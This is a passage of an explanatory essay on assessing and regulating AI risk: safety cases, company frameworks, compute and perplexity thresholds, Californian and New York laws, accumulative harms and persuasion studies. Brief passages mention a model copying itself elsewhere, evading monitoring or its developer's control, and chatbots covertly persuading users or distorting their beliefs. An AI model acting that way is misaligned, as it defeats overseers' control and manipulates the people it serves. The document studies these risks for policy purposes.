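People who disagree about whether to restrict models or strengthen outside defences can also use the calculation to compare the two with the same numbers. With the model on the market, the total is 60 expected deaths a year. Withholding it would prevent 40 of them. Tighter controls that halved the attackers' success at obtaining materials would prevent 30, and would still work if the attackers used a different model.

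### Safeguards and safety cases

Stelling and colleagues sort the measures that keep risk within tolerance into containment, deployment and assurance. Containment measures are security that prevents people from stealing the model and prevents the model from copying itself elsewhere. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A company has to keep testing these measures after release, because attackers find new methods even when the model stays the same. Assurance processes provide positive evidence of safety where the other measures aren't enough.

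One form of assurance is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and the aerospace and car industries also use them. Safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on three kinds of argument: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). In the worked example, a good inability argument would show that volunteers plan no better with the model than without it.

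*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that AI safety cases leave out much of the method used in older industries. There, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at deployment. Engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its test results are only part of the evidence. For a model, those decisions include which data to train on. One AI template cites test results for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but gives no argument for why the results support the claim.

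The method is also hard to transfer because the standard definition, which the paper quotes, requires a system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", and a general-purpose model has neither. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can partly meet this requirement by describing its filters, customers and monitoring. If anyone can download the model, each user chooses the operating environment, so the developer has little evidence to support a control argument.

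### How far companies follow the method

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54 per cent, which they call the peer ceiling.

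| Part of the method | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries. Nuclear operators, for example, already know how to appoint a risk officer, while nobody has decades of experience estimating how much a language model adds to an attack. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

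No company reached 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that aren't defined in measurable terms, so an outsider can't check whether the safeguards are strong enough with a calculation like the one in the worked example. Many frameworks also let the company decide later whether to act, using phrases like "may consider" even for steps as serious as a pause. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Some commitments became weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

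The scores are limited because the assessors judged written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They mostly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a score below the peer ceiling is hard to excuse, since at least one company has already adopted each practice that counts towards that ceiling.

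### Compute thresholds

Thorough evaluations cost a lot, and lawmakers don't want to impose them on every small company with a chatbot. They have therefore looked for a cheap way to pick out the models that deserve attention, and most have chosen a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations used in training. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

Training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

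Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, just over the threshold in California's bills. The developer knows this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its ability. The threshold would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, which did more of its computation while answering. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train will take only about 10²⁵ two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ will miss the new model.

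On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish attributes much recent progress to better algorithms and thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

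The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training, and worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

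A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also more harmless ones. Including harmless models is tolerable if their developers only have to run some tests, but much less so if they face heavy duties. Either way, the threshold can identify which models to assess, but not how much risk they pose.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers instead compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, and that people should therefore track progress in prediction.

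To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text that it didn't see in training and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is the loss, and perplexity is the same information on another scale:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity = e^Loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If that probability rises to one half, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's published scores start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and drop below 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these scores must be on the logarithmic scale.

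Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better tools for monitoring it. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

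Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

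OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

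A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, the scores of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 while their losses barely changed. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. A company that kept to the limit honestly might put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that riskier, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from a badly designed exercise. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

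Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that perplexity scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and which text it uses, so companies can't readily compare them. By this measure, OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though they became far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, reasoning models with public weights improve 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

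Kaplan's best evidence counts against a limit based on loss alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. They still disagree about which other measurements to use and how much weight to give them. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would likewise give monitoring and AI's share of research work at least as much attention as the usual scores.

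Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms as well as larger training runs. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model closely, but a high loss doesn't show that the model is safe. None of these general measures can replace a risk model, because an assessor can't tell from a capability score of 149, for example, which stage of an attack a model would make easier.

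### Catastrophe in American law

California's legislature passed the first major American bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The state could have sued them if such harm occurred.

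Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. Supporters of capability tests could agree with that. He also objected, as supporters of regulation by application might, that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

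A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning. Governments may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it, so that governments can base later laws on what they learn.

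The review argues that much depends on decisions not yet made, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. It also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

The frameworks' weaknesses also weaken the law. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to "consider" a pause is almost impossible to break, so companies may have an incentive to make vague promises unless officials insist on specific ones. The compute threshold is also a problem, since by McCandlish's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

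New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model's release. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use.

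These measures define catastrophe differently:

| Measure | People harmed | Damage | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other harm as grave |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
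| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | Such a weapon; serious crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; a model evading its developer's controls |

SB 53 also requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes would not meet the definition, even if the evidence were clear. The reactor controller from the earlier example would not meet it either if it just let the pressure rise, because that kind of accident isn't on the list of causes.

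The statute contains a version of marginal risk. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that developers build products on. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output by showing that a rival's model would have produced the same thing. This guards against the gradual weakening of standards that Stelling and colleagues fear.

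As reported, the draft covers models that *could* cause harm on the scale of Anthropic's figures, but it doesn't state how likely that harm must be. This is a more serious problem than the one TechSpot mocked, that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem, because every numerical threshold has that fault. The model in the worked example could help someone kill 1,000 people, but on the lowest estimate it adds one expected death every 25 years. A judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before the government can block a release. The companies themselves have failed to define this risk tolerance.

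### The decision on Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the risk of cyberattacks, the company limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its risk model was that attackers and defenders can use the same skill, but defenders need time to install patches, so defenders should get the model first.

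Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and partly supported Anthropic's judgement. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The jump in exploitation matters more for the decision to restrict access, because most attacks use known flaws. A model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if it never finds a new one.

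A seven-month lead also limits what the restriction could achieve. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach the same level by about November, whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic itself launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months with Mythos Preview before the public could use a comparable model. After that, Anthropic was relying on the safeguards as well as the defenders' head start.

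The evidence was strongest on what the model could do and weaker on how it would fare against a well-defended organisation, which UK AISI's tests had not settled. Estimates of how many attackers would try, and how much damage each would do, had to come from sources other than tests of the model. Anthropic could still reasonably decide to hold the model back without those numbers, because a delay of a few months would do little harm compared with a wave of attacks on unpatched systems. A permanent restriction would have needed much better evidence.

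## Small harms that add up across many products

California's SB 53 excludes harms that kill people one at a time from its definition of catastrophe, and a lawsuit over such a harm usually covers one victim and one product. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety work overlooks harms that build up over a long history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect" and say people underestimate these harms because they pay attention to vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They don't claim that gradual harms are as severe as human extinction, only that harms that are hard to see aren't necessarily small.

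### A worked example

In this invented example, chatbots seriously harm one user in 100,000 each year. A billion people use them, across 100 products with 10 million users each.

Cases per product = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 a year

Total cases = 100 products × 100 = 10,000 a year

Each company could truthfully call its 100 cases extremely rare, and it might not notice them. Suppose one person in 1,000 suffers the same kind of injury each year for other reasons. Each product's users would then have 10,000 such injuries, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so the extra 100 cases would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Across all the products, there would be a million injuries from other causes. Chance would move that total by only about 1,000, so the extra 10,000 would stand out. An agency with data from all the companies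 could find a harm that none of them could find alone.

The total also affects which safeguards are worth buying. If each case does $1 million of damage, one product does $100 million a year. A company that had to spend $200 million a year on a detector to prevent this would lose money, and a court weighing risk against utility might well excuse it for not buying one. If all 100 companies could share the same detector, it would prevent $10 billion of damage a year, 50 times its cost.

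In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such cases "extremely rare". Critics quoted in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) replied that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures are estimates of users in distress and don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed.

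Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring a chatbot's own contribution. They used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the rate were one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 with this problem.

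Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to conversations in general. Training models to please users may therefore make the problem worse, and dissatisfied customers won't necessarily correct it.

### The same mistake everywhere

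The worked example would be much the same if each of the 100 products failed for a different reason. But many products use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes, and this changes who gets hurt. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop.

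Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same CV-screening model and it scores each person the same way every time, the chance is one in ten. An auditor who checked the employers separately would find an error rate of 10 per cent in both cases.

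Kleinberg and Raghavan found that monoculture can also hurt the employers. In their model, two firms choose in random order from the same candidates, and each hires the one it ranks highest among those left. Each firm can use its own human ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The second firm to choose does better with an independent ranking, because the shared one repeats any mistakes it made in the first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to adopt the algorithm even though they would hire better people if neither did.

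The total loss when two firms use the same hiring algorithm can be small. Suppose each firm hires one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Human rankings put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors (the Mallows model), the firms hire candidates worth 12.42 in total if both use people and 12.36 if both use the algorithm. If the algorithm were much more accurate, the firms would do better by both using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result rules out serious harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

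Buying models from different suppliers only partly protects against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

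Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is harm. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose the job they like best.

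In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. They gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented candidates, then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The rate of systemic exclusion was 5.6 per cent for models trained only to predict text, and 17.3 per cent after the further training that turns them into assistants.

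Most of the increase came from better agreement about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. But the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. Afterwards the models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older group and 14.5 per cent of the younger one. Human employers discriminate too, but Bone and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the amount varies widely between firms, so a rejected applicant has some chance elsewhere. The experiment used fairly small models and simplified profiles, so the percentages may not apply to real hiring. A regulator could still use the method to measure exclusion across a whole market, which no single employer can do.

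### Slow damage to institutions

Harms from different products can also make each other worse. A person might tell one assistant about an illness, another about debts and a third about a divorce. Each detail might be harmless alone, but a company that combined them would know a good deal about how to exploit that person. Errors can also spread when one AI system uses another's output. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the total of individual harms from a collective harm, in which an institution stops working. If fake evidence becomes so common that courts can't rely on recordings, people who have never seen a fake are harmed too.

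*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that small harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the usual "decisive" scenario, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse.

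Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Faked media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

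The story doesn't separate the two types of risk as neatly as the definitions do. A cyberattack that blacked out three continents would be a catastrophe by any legal definition, even without the earlier disruptions, which mainly explain why society can't recover. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore most useful as a warning that the same attack could do far more damage to a less resilient society, so an assessor shouldn't treat the damage from an attack as fixed.

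Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People organise, governments change course, and conflict over a technology can slow or redirect it. Jedlička still thinks that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause serious social upheaval. The objection is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, but the 2040 story contains very little effective opposition.

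Kasirzadeh expects damage from AI to weaken the institutions that repair it, while Jedlička expects it to provoke people into repairing more. In an invented example, AI does 5 units of new damage to institutions each year. If society repairs 20 per cent of the outstanding damage each year, the total levels off at 25 units (5 ÷ 0.2). If it repairs only 5 per cent, the total rises towards 100 units. A society that collapses at 60 units would survive in the first case but not in the second. Nobody has measured how fast AI does this damage or how fast society repairs it, and Kasirzadeh does not specify the point of collapse.

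*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower process that needs no triggering event. As AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, institutions depend less on people and gradually stop serving them. Recalling a product wouldn't help, because every product might be working as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the hazard here is AI's general ability, which people largely want, so society would have to manage most of the risk after deployment, for example by making sure people without jobs can still meet their needs.

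Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to address decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for accumulative ones, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. The second recommendation doesn't depend on the prediction of collapse, because fraud, lost privacy and unfair hiring are worth tracking even if society always recovers.

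### Persuading one person and persuading a population

Political persuasion by AI looks like a clear case of a small effect on a vast audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest study of it, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

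The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Telling models to pack their arguments with facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In a follow-up on an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured actions such as signing petitions, found that conversations can change behaviour too.

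Multiplying a result like this by the number of people who use chatbots would be misleading. A shift of 12 points on a scale doesn't mean that 12 per cent of people changed their vote, and the participants had agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it, and then for an eight-week experiment.

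For eight weeks, one group of participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, secret persuasion shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21.

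Opportunities were part of the problem. After five weeks only a third of the group had met any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. The effect on a population depends on both reach and strength:

Average effect = added share who receive the argument × effect on those who receive it

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

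Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half. The weakness of the secret argument reduced it more. Even among people who received that argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation (0.068 ÷ 0.36). A brief remark in a conversation about household bills is less convincing than a long discussion. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

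Small effects can still matter in politics. If half of all voters used a chatbot that moved 1 per cent of its users from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one percentage point, enough to decide a very close election. But if a rival chatbot with the same audience moved as many voters the other way, the effects on the result would roughly cancel, even though both companies had manipulated their users.

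Marketing differs because a shopper has already asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

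| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Recommended by a persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The rate with the persuasive chatbot was nearly three times the rate with search, and labels made no statistically significant difference. This effect should carry over to a large population better than the political one, because every customer who asks for advice gives the chatbot a chance to steer them. If a chatbot handled a billion purchases a year and steered 39 per cent of them towards something worth $1 less to the buyer, customers would lose $390 million, though hardly anyone would complain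 about losing $1. Unlike political effects, these losses add up even when rival sellers steer people towards different products.

To test whether the books were worth less, Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book. Those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others. The share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points after participants learned which books were sponsored. A chatbot can therefore have a large effect on choices and a much smaller effect on welfare, so an assessor who multiplied the effect on choices by the number of shoppers would overstate the harm.

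### What pesticide law adds up

American pesticide regulators faced a similar problem in adding up exposures. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* (2002), assessors had historically looked at one chemical and one route into the body at a time, such as residues on food. In 1996 Congress required the agency to consider two kinds of total. Aggregate exposure is a person's exposure to one chemical by every route outside work, including food, drinking water and use around the home. Cumulative exposure covers several chemicals that harm the body in the same way, or in the law's terms have "a common mechanism of toxicity".

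Suppose that up to 10 units a day of a chemical is safe, and that a child gets 4 units from food, 3 from water and 4 from a treated lawn. Each source is below the limit, but the child's aggregate exposure is 11 units. If the child instead gets a total of 8 units, plus 6 units of a second chemical that acts the same way but is half as strong, the cumulative exposure is again 11 (8 + 6 × 0.5). *The Food Quality Protection Act* (Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, 1998) explains that the legal limit on residues must provide a reasonable certainty that aggregate exposure will cause no harm. The EPA must also consider whether infants and children are especially susceptible.

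EPA adds up the risks of similar pesticides only when they cause harm through the same mechanism. It carried out cumulative assessments for five groups of pesticides, but found that two other families, thiocarbamates and dithiocarbamates, did not share a mechanism. EPA's *Cumulative Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* describes how the agency used national surveys of what people eat and drink to estimate exposure.

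For AI, an aggregate assessment would cover one model across every product that contains it. A teenager might be flattered by the same model in a homework tool, a game and a companion app. In the worked example, if each person used five of the products, the billion users would be 200 million people, each with a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000. A cumulative assessment would combine the risks from different companies' models that cause the same harm in the same way, such as chatbots that encourage delusions by agreeing with them. It would not add a biased hiring decision to a privacy breach just because AI caused both.

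An assessor would need to know which model is in each product, how many people use it and for how long, and how the harm rises with use. They would also need incident reports that use the same categories. Neither a count of injuries nor a count of users means much without the other. *AI Harmonics* (2025) lists several dimensions that the OECD uses to describe AI harm, including severity, scope, geographic scale and how easy it is to quantify. These could help databases record harms consistently, but harms that nobody notices would still be missing.

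Public collections of AI incidents include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend heavily on news reports, so they are better at recording a chatbot linked to a death than an older applicant whom nine employers quietly turned down. Official monitoring is also limited. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, criticises this monitoring for focusing on technical compliance and serious incidents and giving little attention to long-term effects on society.

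AI has no equivalent yet of the food surveys, and usage figures come mostly from companies that choose to publish them. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. An assessor of political persuasion needs exposure figures like this, but this one covers only one company for one week.

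### Benefits and causes

A total of harms can mislead if nobody counts the benefits. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely, at least briefly, after using AI companions. If the 100 products in the worked example caused 10,000 serious injuries a year but prevented 15,000 similar ones, banning them would lead to 5,000 more injuries each year. The 10,000 injuries would still matter, because safer designs might prevent many of them without losing the benefits. An average can also hide harm to one group, such as teenagers who become more isolated while most adults feel better.

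Causes are harder to establish. OpenAI responded to concern about its figures on distress by saying that mental ill-health is "universally present in human societies", as quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. That is true, and lonely or ill people may be more likely to use a chatbot. In the worked example, a million injuries have other causes. If chatbot users were 1 per cent more prone to such injuries than the comparison group, that would produce 10,000 extra cases, as many as the chatbots caused. Pooling the data does not remove this bias, although it removes most of the effect of chance.

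An experiment could remove the bias. Suppose one feature, such as excessive agreement, causes all the harm, and the companies switch it off for a randomly chosen tenth of their users. One company would expect about 1,000 injuries among its million users without the feature and 1,010 for every million with it, a difference far too small to detect. All 100 companies together would expect 100,000 injuries among their 100 million users without the feature and 101,000 for every 100 million with it, a difference of about three times the usual chance variation. The companies would have to agree on the feature, the trial and the definition of an injury, and find a way to learn what happened to people after they closed the app.

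## Laws and proposals that combine the two

No law yet requires large numbers of companies to pool their data on injuries. The European Union has gone furthest towards examining both products and models, and it covers both in one statute, the AI Act. Some of the Act's rules classify applications by purpose. Others impose duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for especially powerful ones. American proposals would start with either the company that develops AI or the industry that uses it, and safety engineers have made other suggestions. All of these approaches depend on companies disclosing information they might prefer to keep private, either to each other or to a regulator.

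### One Act, two sets of rules

The rules on applications resemble product law. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. The next covers high-risk uses, which include scoring exams, refusing loans and sorting CVs. For some other systems, the only duty is to disclose that they are AI, and the rest carry no special duties.

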